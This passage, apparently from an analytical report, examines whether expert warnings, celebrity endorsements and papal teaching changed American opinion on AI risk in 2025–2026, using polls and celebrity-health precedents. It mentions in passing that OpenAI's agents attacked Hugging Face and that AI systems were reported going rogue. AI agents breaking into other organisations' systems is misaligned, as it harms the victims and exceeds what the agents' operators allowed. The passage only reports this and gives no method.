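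The ranking can help a campaigner choose a single advertisement, but it can't show that extinction warnings have no effect, because one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people more willing to act. Participants also read short slogans, whereas the warnings of 2023 and 2026 drew much of their force from the people who signed them.

### Repeated polls in 2026

By September 2026 there were many more warnings for the public to notice. Besides Amodei's essay and Hinton's briefing, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned because he feared AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults for Reuters from September 17 to 20, beginning the day after the briefing. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 percent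 said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

The 69 percent who said they had followed the calls for a slowdown probably include people who only saw a headline, and some who said yes because the question had just told them the news. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) found that in late May only about two-thirds of Americans had heard even a little about the soccer World Cup their country was about to host. It would be surprising if more people had followed a dispute about the pace of AI research. The calls clearly reached far more people than usually hear of an open letter, but the share who could have described them unprompted was probably well below 69 percent.

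#### Whether the September rise was real

The same poll found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. Weighting adds uncertainty to both polls, so the usual threshold for a change between two samples must be multiplied by √d, where d is the design effect. Ipsos conducted three polls for Reuters between July 29 and August 31, and The Straits Times doesn't say which one produced the 36 percent. The first was the largest, with 4,505 adults and a design effect of 1.07 (Ipsos, 2026).

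| Source of the August figure | Change needed to exceed sampling error | Actual change | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poll of 4,505 adults | 3.1 points | 3 points | About 6 times in 100 |
| A poll the size of September's | 3.9 points | 3 points | About 13 times in 100 |

The rise falls short in both cases, though only barely in the first. Rounding adds doubt, because the unrounded figures could differ by 2 to 4 points. A small real increase is quite likely, but the poll can't establish it.

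Opinion of AI was also getting worse before September. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more to hurt than help society rose from 44 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026, or roughly 0.7 points a month. AP-NORC interviewed 1,036 adults for the later figure between July 29 and August 10, and the rise is more than chance would explain if the 2025 sample was about as large. If the Reuters/Ipsos measure was rising at a similar rate, the September warnings would account for only about 2 of the 3 points, and a steady rise would keep producing record highs even without warnings.

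#### The same question a year apart

Ipsos asked directly about the danger in its next AI survey for Reuters, from September 30 to October 5. Sixty-two percent of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes this as roughly the same share of voters as in August 2025, so both figures are for registered voters. Even if each poll had reached only 1,000 voters, chance would have been unlikely to explain a change of more than about 4 points.

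The October 2025 statement against superintelligence, the employees' letter, Amodei's essay, Hinton's briefing and the resignation at Anthropic all came in the fourteen months between these polls. Together they seem to have made little or no difference to the share of voters who accept that AI could endanger humanity. That share was also very close to the 61 percent of Americans who said in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilization, although that poll used different wording and surveyed a different group.

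Because the question uses the word "could", it may not detect changes in how likely voters think the danger is. A voter who thought the danger barely possible in 2025 and likely in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. A question with degrees of likelihood or concern might have detected such a change.

The September and October results don't form a single trend, because the first cover all adults and the second registered voters. In August 2025, Ipsos found that 67 percent of Americans expected AI to have consequences that people ultimately couldn't control, as it reported in *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The lower figure of 62 percent in October 2026 doesn't show that concern fell, because the questions and groups were different. According to Futurism, the same 2025 survey found that 47 percent considered AI bad for humanity. That isn't comparable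 with the 39 percent who saw a negative effect on society a year later.

Answer options also affect these results. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, so nearly everyone took a side (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In the September poll for Reuters, 39 percent chose negative and 11 percent chose positive, while half the sample chose neither. Ipsos reported a similar result in *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), with 35 percent negative and 10 percent positive, and said most people considered the effect mixed.

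| Repeated question | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for America (Napolitan News Service, voters) | 28%, July 2025 | 40%, December 2025 | October 2025 statement |
| AI will do more to hurt society (AP-NORC, adults) | 44%, 2025 | 52%, July–August 2026 | Employees' letter |
| AI has a negative effect on society (The Straits Times, from Reuters/Ipsos, adults) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Amodei's essay, Hinton's briefing |
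| AI could risk humankind's future (CNA, from Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | Roughly 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | All of the above |

The largest jump, 12 points, came in the second half of 2025, months before the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. It was too large to be due to chance. It followed both the news coverage of Adam Raine's death and the October statement, so it doesn't clearly support either explanation.

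Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened after two years of improvement, with the sharpest change among young adults.

### AI among voters' priorities

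AI was not a leading concern for American voters in the summer of 2026, even though dislike of it had grown. From July 6 to 12, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates in their district talk about. Pew listed every answer that at least 4 percent of respondents gave, and AI was not among them.

| Issue voters most wanted candidates to discuss | Percent of registered voters |
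|---|---|
| The economy, all answers | 29 |
| – of which cost of living | 15 |
| Government ethics and reform | 9 |
| Immigration | 7 |
| Health care | 5 |
| Foreign policy | 4 |
| Donald Trump | 4 |
| AI | Below 4 |

This open question isn't quite the same as asking for the country's most important problem, because someone could consider AI the most important problem and still see no point in hearing a local candidate discuss it. The result is consistent with Jain's finding a month earlier that 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, since it is reasonable for the share to be higher when people can choose two.

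Both polls came before the July letter and the September warnings, and AI may have become more important to voters since. In early October, CNA called AI a significant campaign issue. But that describes what candidates and journalists were talking about, and voters don't always share their priorities.

Other issues had little chance of overtaking cost of living as voters' top concern. The share of Americans who called it the most important factor in their midterm vote rose from 39 percent in January to 48 percent around the start of August. Ipsos' *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026) reported 47 percent among registered voters at the end of August. The 9-point rise since January is a large change in salience. If AI had gained even half as much since July, it would have been near the top of Pew's list.

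Pew's categories may hide some concern about AI. A voter who fears that a data center will raise her electricity bill might answer "cost of living," and one who fears that software will take his job might answer "the economy." Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in June 2025, when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but often mentioned AI when they talked about other problems. AI could therefore influence votes without appearing in a list of issues, though mostly through concern about jobs and bills rather than fear of extinction.

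### Warnings and events in 2026

Several developments besides the warnings could have turned Americans against AI in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, workers feared for their jobs, towns fought over data centers, and politicians campaigned on all of these issues.

#### Jobs and data centers

Fear for jobs is much more common than fear of extinction. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 18 percent expected an increase. In June, half of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). By October, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 74 percent said the same of foreign workers and 60 percent said it of illegal immigration.

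Job fears remain a strong candidate for explaining why attitudes to AI became more negative. CBS News pointed out in *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) that a majority had expected job losses throughout the previous year. A constant level of fear couldn't explain the change in attitudes, but Quinnipiac University found that the share expecting job losses rose 14 points over nearly the same period.

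Data centers probably contributed too, and people can object to their noise and water use without having heard an expert warn about AI. In May, 55 percent of Americans told Ipsos they would oppose a data center in their community. In September, 69 percent were concerned about the growth in construction, and 37 percent were very concerned. Concerned respondents most often mentioned water supplies (50 percent), the electrical grid (41 percent) and utility bills (35 percent).

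#### Party politics

Public figures can change opinion through elite cues, signals from politicians and experts that people use to decide what to think. A scientist's warning is one such cue, and a politician's reaction to it is another. Senator Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, both called for federal action on AI. Trump supported rapid development and called the warnings a "hoax."

Republicans may have followed Trump's cue. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 40 percent of Democrats but only 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. In April 2023, the parties had barely differed on the question of AI ending the human race. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in a poll that ended on March 2, 2026, 58 percent of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control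 of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters.

These polls don't prove a reversal. Being concerned about AI taking control differs from seeing a high risk of extinction, and the Fox News sample of 1,004 voters included few enough Republicans that the margin of error for their answers is perhaps 5 points. If the change is real, a before-and-after comparison of the whole population could miss much of the warnings' effect, because a warning that alarmed Democrats and led Trump to reassure Republicans might leave the national average almost unchanged.

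Campaigning for the US midterms can't fully explain pessimism about AI. Ipsos found that people in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most other countries. The pattern was already present in 2025.

#### Dividing the credit

The best case for the warnings starts with their reach. Even if many of the 69 percent who noticed them had only glanced at a headline, the calls for a slowdown seem to have reached more people than the Hugging Face attack that helped prompt them. Most participants in Engagious's August groups had never heard of the attack. Company heads rarely ask for limits on their own industry, which made the calls newsworthy. In the September poll, 55 percent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad.

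But many Americans wanted AI companies to slow down well before the companies proposed it. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent said that businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In May 2026, nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The September answers could therefore reflect an opinion that people already held before the latest news.

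The opinions that changed are part of the evidence that events mattered more than warnings. The warnings were chiefly about loss of control and extinction, so if they were the main cause, belief in those dangers should have risen most. But the share of voters who thought AI could endanger humankind stayed about the same, while anger, expectations of harm to society and fear for jobs all grew. People seem to have become more hostile to AI mainly for reasons that had little to do with a possible AI takeover.

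One exception is the Existential Risk Observatory's finding that the share of Americans who named AI without prompting as a likely cause of extinction rose from 24 to 34 percent between December 2025 and August 2026. Warnings and reports of AI systems going rogue could both have brought an existing worry to mind without persuading anyone new. This effect, known as agenda-setting, would explain why unprompted awareness rose while the answer to a direct question did not. The August poll preceded the September warnings, so only earlier warnings could have contributed.

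It may be impossible to say what percentage of the change came from warnings. Suppose the attack on Hugging Face alone would have raised concern by 1 point, the warnings alone by nothing, and both together by 3. Then 2 of the 3 points would have disappeared without the warnings, and all 3 without the attack. These losses add up to 5 points, more than the entire rise, because the attack and the warnings made each other more effective. Something like this may well have happened in 2026. Hinton and Amodei used the attack as evidence, and without their warnings many people might have taken it for an ordinary computer-security story.

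Everyday grievances and the events of the past year probably explain most of the growing hostility to AI, because much of it appeared before the companies called for a slowdown and concerned other harms. The warnings probably did more to spread the idea of a slowdown than to increase fear. Pollsters could test this at little cost. Ipsos already surveys Americans for Reuters several times in some months. If it asked the same question about extinction each time, it would have a baseline from just days before the next warning. It could also ask people to describe the latest AI news in their own words before mentioning any warning, to learn whether they remembered a scientist, a rogue program or a nearby data center.

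## Celebrity endorsements, for other causes and for AI

Few Americans know who Geoffrey Hinton is, but most have heard of Prince Harry and the Pope, who have both spoken out about AI. Celebrities reach more people than scientists do, but the public has no particular reason to think they understand the subject. Celebrity campaigns for other causes have sometimes drawn enormous attention, which usually faded within days or weeks. For AI, famous supporters have brought headlines and signatures, but the polls released around the same time can't show whether the endorsements changed public opinion.

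### How a celebrity can draw attention to an issue

Celebrities attract coverage that an issue might not get by itself. An editor with no interest in a petition about AI may still run a story about a duke who signed it. People who avoid political news may then see the story in an entertainment program or on Instagram. Some people also trust a celebrity more than a politician or a company, so they may take the warning more seriously.

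Trust can help persuade people, while coverage and reach mostly make them notice an issue. Suppose Denise, the hypothetical poll respondent who put grocery prices first, reads about the royal family and skips everything about politics. She learns that Prince Harry wants to ban superintelligence, searches for the word online, and decides he is talking nonsense. He has made her think about AI, which is agenda-setting, but he hasn't persuaded her. She would raise the number of searches for "superintelligence" but not the share of people who want to ban it.

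### Angelina Jolie's article on genetic testing

On May 14, 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times that she carried a BRCA1 mutation, which gives women a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and that she had had a preventive double mastectomy. Researchers have measured the article's effects unusually well because American insurers keep records of genetic tests and operations.

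Boston University reported that the National Cancer Institute's fact sheet on preventive mastectomy received 69,000 page views that day, compared with 87 a week earlier. But searches about breast cancer and genetics were back to normal by the start of the second week, according to research by Noar and colleagues reviewed in PLOS Blogs' *The Angelina Effect and the Mixed Blessing of Celebrities and Risk Awareness*.

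#### Tests and operations

Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter*, examined whether women acted on the article. They used insurance claims from 9.5 million American women aged 18 to 64 and compared BRCA testing in the 15 business days before and after publication. To allow for any seasonal change, they subtracted the change over the same weeks of 2012. The effect on daily tests per 100,000 women was

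(1.13 − 0.71) − (0.55 − 0.58) = 0.45

That is a 64 percent increase, but few women had the test to begin with. Over 15 business days, it amounts to about 7 extra tests per 100,000 women, too few for any opinion poll to have detected.

The extra tests don't seem to have led to many operations. medwireNews (2016) reported that Desai and Jena found no change in the overall mastectomy rate, while the share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10 to 7 percent. Extra tests that found nothing would produce such a fall. If 100 tests lead to 10 operations and another 43 lead to none, the rate drops to 7 percent. Desai and Jena concluded that a celebrity can reach a broad audience without reaching the people who would benefit most.

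That conclusion may be too harsh. FORCE's *Angelina Jolie spoke out on BRCA testing* (2017), published by a charity for people at risk of hereditary cancer, pointed out that in 2013 insurers generally paid for the test only if a woman had a family history of these cancers, had certain ancestry, or had had cancer herself at a young age. The additional women tested were therefore probably at higher risk than average, and a negative result may have spared some of them an operation.

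*Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US* (Liede, Cai and colleagues, 2018) used the same insurance database and did find an effect on surgery. The team, which included several researchers from the drug company Amgen, followed women until 2016 and dropped each woman from the data once she was diagnosed with breast or ovarian cancer, so that operations to treat cancer could not hide a change in preventive ones. The rate of preventive mastectomies grew by 0.2 percent a month before the article and by 0.9 percent a month afterward.

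That acceleration is hard to attribute to Jolie. When Liede and colleagues also excluded women with very early, noninvasive tumors, the two periods still differed overall, but the acceleration was no longer statistically significant. Jolie's article also had no clear effect on surgery among women who had already taken a BRCA test, although they were the ones who knew whether they shared her mutation.

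Even on testing, the article's main effect may have been to bring forward an increase that was already under way. Liede and colleagues estimate that testing jumped from 16.0 to 20.7 per 100,000 women between May and June 2013, but that its growth then slowed from 2 to 0.5 percent a month. If the earlier growth had continued without the article, testing would have caught up with its actual level after about a year and a half.

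Other news makes the longer comparisons harder to interpret. The Supreme Court ruled on patents for the BRCA genes a month after the article, which could have affected Liede and colleagues' results but not Desai and Jena's three-week comparison. In Britain, referrals for testing peaked in July and subsided by the end of the year. *The Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans and colleagues, 2014) notes that new national guidelines on familial breast cancer came out on June 26.

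#### What people learned

Most American adults heard about Jolie's operation, but few understood her cancer risk. Three weeks after the article, Borzekowski and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 adults in the United States. Newswise's *Awareness of Angelina Jolie's preventive mastectomy not linked to greater knowledge* reports that three in four knew about the operation. Nearly half of those people could recall how high her risk of breast cancer had been, but fewer than 10 percent of that group knew enough to compare it with an average woman's risk. Multiplied together, these shares suggest that fewer than 4 adults in 100 could both recall her risk and make that comparison.

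Jolie's story may even have falsely reassured some people. Among respondents with a close relative who had cancer, 39 percent of those who knew the story thought their own risk was above average, compared with 59 percent of those who didn't know it. Perhaps her risk was so high that theirs seemed ordinary by comparison. People who follow celebrity news may also differ from people who don't, so the story may not have caused the whole gap.

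Of those who knew Jolie's story, 61 percent had heard it on national or local television, 22 percent from entertainment news, and only 3 percent had read her article. Journalists therefore controlled most of what the public learned. According to PLOS Blogs, a study of 103 newspaper articles found that journalists overlooked how rare her situation was.

In *Angelina Jolie’s Announcement Encouraged Some Patients’ To Get Tested For Breast Cancer*, Kosenko explained that Jolie's story had more impact on people who identified with her or thought of her as a friend. Her survey had only 356 participants and was not representative, but a review of earlier cases found the same pattern. Celebrities may therefore have the most influence on people who already feel close to them.

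### Leonardo DiCaprio's Oscar speech

On February 28, 2016, the actor Leonardo DiCaprio called for action on climate change in his Oscar acceptance speech. About 34.5 million people were watching live. Leas, Althouse and colleagues (2016), in *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy*, used earlier data to forecast how many tweets, Google searches and news stories about climate change there would have been without the speech, then compared the forecasts with the actual numbers.

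Tweets mentioning climate change or global warming rose to more than 250,000 that day, 636 percent above forecast. Searches for "climate change" were 261 percent above forecast that day, 78 percent the day after and 39 percent four days later. Searches also rose for things DiCaprio had mentioned, such as "hottest year," but not for "electric car," which he hadn't mentioned, so the speech very likely caused the increase.

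Still, few people searched compared with the size of the audience. Leas and colleagues estimated that there were about 104,000 searches for "climate change" and 216,000 for "global warming" while interest was high. Even if each search had come from a different viewer, fewer than 1 percent of the live audience would have looked up either term.

Leas and colleagues also compared the speech with the 2015 United Nations climate conference and found that the speech's effect on Twitter was 3.2 times the conference's daily average. This comparison favors DiCaprio because it sets his single best day against the average of a 13-day event. Tweets during the conference averaged 200 percent above the forecast, so the whole conference produced about 26 ordinary days' worth of extra tweets, compared with about 6 for the day of the speech.

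News coverage was 54 percent above the forecast, but the margin of error ran from −144 to +247 percent. Coverage can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the estimate is too imprecise to be very useful. Leas and colleagues concluded that the public had responded without any similar rise in traditional news, but they could have missed a doubling or tripling of coverage. They didn't measure opinion and left open whether such a speech changes minds or inspires action.

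### Why other studies find so little

Research on celebrity advocacy in general is much less encouraging. *Star Power* (Thrall et al., 2008) found that celebrities win little lasting news coverage for their causes. *Signifying the Public* (Brockington and Henson, 2015) found that few people connect celebrities with the causes they support. A campaign is unlikely to benefit from a celebrity's reputation if the public doesn't know the celebrity is involved.

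These findings are compatible with the large effects of Jolie and DiCaprio because researchers tend to study striking cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 celebrities endorse a cause in a year and 10 of them set off a visible surge in searches. Researchers will notice those 10 and report large effects. A survey about the other 990 will find that almost nobody remembers their endorsements.

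The medical research shows signs of this selection. In a PLOS Blogs post, Hilda Bastian describes a review of 19 studies of public figures' cancer announcements, 10 of them about breast cancer. She could find no study of the actress Farrah Fawcett, whose anal cancer was very public. Leas and colleagues list several other celebrities whose disclosures led to surges of interest, but none whose appeal failed.

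Celebrities also seem to have longer-lasting effects when they tell a personal story and people have something specific to do. The swimmer Rikako Ikee disclosed in February 2019 that she had leukemia, and 11,662 people in Japan registered as bone marrow donors that month, compared with 2,570 in February 2018. *Trends in Bone Marrow Donor Registration in Japan Following a Celebrity's Disclosure* estimates that registrations were still well above normal five months later.

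| Event | What people did | Increase at the start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolie's article, 2013 | Searched about breast cancer and genetics | Sharp rise | Back to normal by the second week |
| DiCaprio's speech, 2016 | Searched for "climate change" | 261% | 39% after four days |
| Ikee's disclosure, 2019 | Registered as bone marrow donors | 348% | 27% after five months |

Getting people to take a specific action doesn't guarantee a useful result. The Japanese study found no evidence that the number of transplants rose. After the singer Kylie Minogue disclosed that she had breast cancer, biopsies surged for a few months among Australian women aged 25 to 44, but diagnoses did not increase. Most of these women were too young to benefit from screening.

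Celebrity warnings about AI are more like DiCaprio's speech than Jolie's article. A reader who learns that Prince Harry fears superintelligence can sign a petition or contact a politician, but can't take a test to see if she is in danger. The AI story most like Jolie's was the death of Adam Raine, whose family was not famous. Searches for "AI regulation" rose along with searches about his suicide, so a personal story may matter more than a famous name.

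### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists a very mixed group of signers.

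| Field | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| Science | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell |
| Royalty | Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
| Entertainment | The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am |
| Politics and the military | Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama; the retired admiral Mike Mullen |
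| Conservative media | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Religion | Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim |
| Business | Steve Wozniak of Apple, Richard Branson of Virgin |

Editors favored the famous names in their headlines. Fortune ran the Associated Press report by O'Brien (2025) as *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Transformer published *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, and Gizmodo published *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. None of these headlines mentions Hinton or Bengio, although both signed and know far more about AI than anyone named in them.

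The statement the royal couple signed may not have needed celebrities to get coverage. The extinction statement of May 2023 was known mainly for the scientists and company heads who signed it, and it still produced the peak in searches for "AI extinction." The search data that Trippenbach and colleagues plotted end in September 2025, too early to show whether the royal couple's statement drew more searches.

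The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and pointed to coverage by outlets including Fox, CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and The Washington Post. The signatures and coverage don't show an effect on public opinion, since people who sign a petition mostly agree with it already and a list of outlets doesn't show how many people saw the reports. They also don't show any effect on companies. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the group's 2023 letter.

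#### The poll released with it

The Future of Life Institute released a poll to show that the public agreed with the signers. According to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent of American adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

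The poll's interviews took place between September 29 and October 5, more than two weeks before the statement came out, so they can't show whether the statement changed anyone's mind. Most respondents already favored caution, which suggests that celebrities weren't needed to create this support.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, includes the description that respondents read just before answering. The 2,000 respondents read what superhuman AI might do, that many researchers thought it could follow within months or weeks of expert-level AI, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Many had probably never considered the question before, so their answers are weak evidence of a settled demand for a ban.

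Some answers were also hard to reconcile. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, and even more supported regulating AI like software, so at least a quarter must have supported both. Some may have wanted a pause followed by light rules, but others probably agreed with any proposal that sounded responsible.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the poll showed that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently got this number by subtracting from 100 the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible. The other 95 percent includes people who were unsure and people who would let companies develop the technology through normal business processes. The 64 percent figure is a much better estimate of support for what the statement asked for.

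*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of principles from a coalition of advocacy groups, cites a March 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters in which 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence under similar conditions. That is 5 points higher than in the previous autumn's poll, slightly more than chance would explain. But the autumn poll covered all adults, not only likely voters, and the questions differed, so support may not have grown.

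### Pope Leo XIV's warnings in 2026

The most prominent endorsement of AI safety in 2026 came from Pope Leo XIV. On May 25, he released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) about AI, with Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah beside him at the Vatican. Ahmed reported in *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI* that the Pope deliberately chose the strong word "disarm." He was asking people to end an armed and competitive approach to AI rather than to abandon the technology.

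Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* describes an encyclical of about 42,300 words that covers weapons, job losses, the concentration of wealth and the protection of children. Human extinction is not its main subject, so the encyclical could make people more worried about AI without making them more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction.

Pope Leo XIV has warned about AI repeatedly. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). He gave further warnings at the Vatican on September 24 (The News International, 2026, *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight*). Days later, on his flight home from France, reporters asked him about catastrophic risk. He said that people should take the experts' concerns seriously,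 but added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*).

The encyclical reached people who don't usually read papal documents. WTOP News' *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) took its title from a post by an Instagram meme account with more than 3 million followers, whose owner added, "I'm not even Catholic." Influential people also endorsed the encyclical, and McLellan (2026) was still reporting new endorsements three months later in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*. But viral posts are only anecdotal evidence, and the poll that followed the encyclical most closely was about the Pope himself. Scanlon, in *Poll: Pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical*, reported that the Pope's net favorability was 54 points higher than Donald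 Trump's. That result doesn't show whether the Pope's admirers had changed their minds about AI.

The two Annenberg surveys happened to be conducted before and after the encyclical, so they provide a rough test of its effect. The share of Americans who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI did not change measurably, and neither did the share who expected it to be bad for the country. But most people had already heard a lot about AI by then, and neither question was about the Pope's arguments.

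### Whether celebrities trivialize the issue

Critics of celebrity advocacy worry that it reduces a technical question to slogans. Some of the statements about superintelligence support this worry. Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that nobody could understand or control. The definition in the announcement does not include this, and the statement he signed would allow development once scientists agreed that superintelligence could be controlled. The signers also disagreed about what they were asking for. Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Russell said that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures.

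Public discussion of a detailed text can lose the details. One viral post about the encyclical praised the Pope for calling AI an affront to God, but Engadget quoted him as saying that it should not be seen "as a force antagonistic to humanity." ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026) criticized some readers for dismissing the encyclical as weak and others for taking it as a declaration of war on AI. Similarly, many of Jolie's readers remembered her risk of cancer, but few could say what it meant for anyone else.

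Defenders of celebrity advocacy can reply that without it a cause often gets no attention, and that experts can supply the detail once people are interested. Leas and colleagues recommended that experts do this after finding that scientists had done little to build on DiCaprio's speech. This was easier with the superintelligence statement because scientists such as Bengio had signed it and were ready to explain their reasons.

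A famous person can also start a serious argument. Mint's *'Orwell foretold in 1984'* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, agreed with the Pope that AI should serve people but asked how to stop governments from using safety powers for censorship and surveillance. Blake Scholl, who runs an aircraft company, objected that technological revolutions create jobs as well as destroying them. Both men took the Pope's encyclical seriously, but they already followed technology closely and probably would have been interested in the subject without it.

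### Whether celebrities divide the public by party

A celebrity's opponents may reject a warning because of who gave it. The Pope is popular overall, but *53% of Americans Like Pope Leo XIV Speaking on Political Issues* (2026), from the partisan website Independent Sentinel, reproduced an April Rasmussen Reports poll in which 72 percent of Democrats and only 41 percent of Republicans viewed him favorably. The poll came before the encyclical, so AI did not cause the gap. But when the Pope contradicted Trump about AI in September, many Republicans had to choose between the two when they already supported Trump and didn't much like the Pope.

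ChinaTalk argues that people trust the Pope on AI because he isn't trying to sell them anything and tries to stay above ordinary politics. This gives him an advantage over Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies profit from the technology. But some commentators took Olah's presence at the launch as a sign that Anthropic had influenced the Church. ChinaTalk rejects this, noting that the encyclical criticizes companies like Anthropic, but few people who saw a picture of Olah with the Pope will probably have read that criticism.

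The organizers of the superintelligence statement tried to avoid a partisan split by recruiting signatories from both sides. A conservative who distrusts Susan Rice may listen to Glenn Beck, and the odd pairing of Prince Harry with Steve Bannon was newsworthy. But the list could also put people off, because nearly every reader will find someone on it they dislike. The effect should depend on whether readers judge the statement by the signatory they like most or the one they like least. The poll released with the statement breaks down responses by party, but it can't show how the list affected opinion because respondents answered before they could have seen it.

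## Why attention fades while warnings continue

Four days after Leonardo DiCaprio's Oscar speech about climate change, searches for the term had lost most of their initial increase, though the problem was as serious as before. Warnings about AI can lose public attention in the same way. Researchers have attributed this decline to the cost of solutions, limited space in the news, competing worries, forgetting and false alarms. These explanations could all be partly true, but they imply different effects when someone repeats a warning.

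### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that Americans' sense of crisis in their own country mostly reflects a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom, and has little to do with how bad conditions are. He described the cycle's five stages in a passage that *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints.

1. Pre-problem stage. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but few other people have noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are once the public becomes interested, as with racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States.
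2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the riots of 1965 to 1967, make people aware of the problem. They are alarmed but also confident that society can solve it soon, partly because Americans press their politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.
3. Realizing the cost. People gradually see that a solution would require money and sacrifice, often from those who benefit from the present arrangements. Cars cause smog and congestion, for example, but millions of people like driving them.
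4. Decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and some are bored. By then another problem is usually causing alarm.
5. Post-problem stage. The problem gets little attention apart from "spasmodic recurrences of interest." Agencies created during the alarm usually survive, and the problem gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

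Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that harm a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, and that result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority. The problem must also lack exciting qualities or have lost them. For example, public interest in the causes of the riots fell sharply once television stopped showing the riots every night.

Existential risk from AI fits some of these conditions better than others. Many people use chatbots and large companies profit from them, so many people benefit from the present arrangements. Extinction would harm everyone rather than a minority, but nobody suffers from it beforehand, so daily life offers even fewer reminders of it than of poverty. AI agents breaking into another company's computers make an exciting story, at least while the story is new. The claim that a problem is worst before the public notices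 it fits AI badly, because people who warn about AI expect the danger to grow as systems improve.

If Downs was right, people who hear a warning repeated while interest is declining have already decided that the subject is expensive, frightening or dull. More evidence of the danger would do little to regain their attention, but a dramatic event or a link to another problem already getting attention could.

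#### How well the cycle fits the evidence

Downs based the cycle on his impressions of public life and did not measure attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it on 2,071 changes to the organization of the U.S. federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, including the creation, replacement and abolition of agencies. They found that changes in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern.

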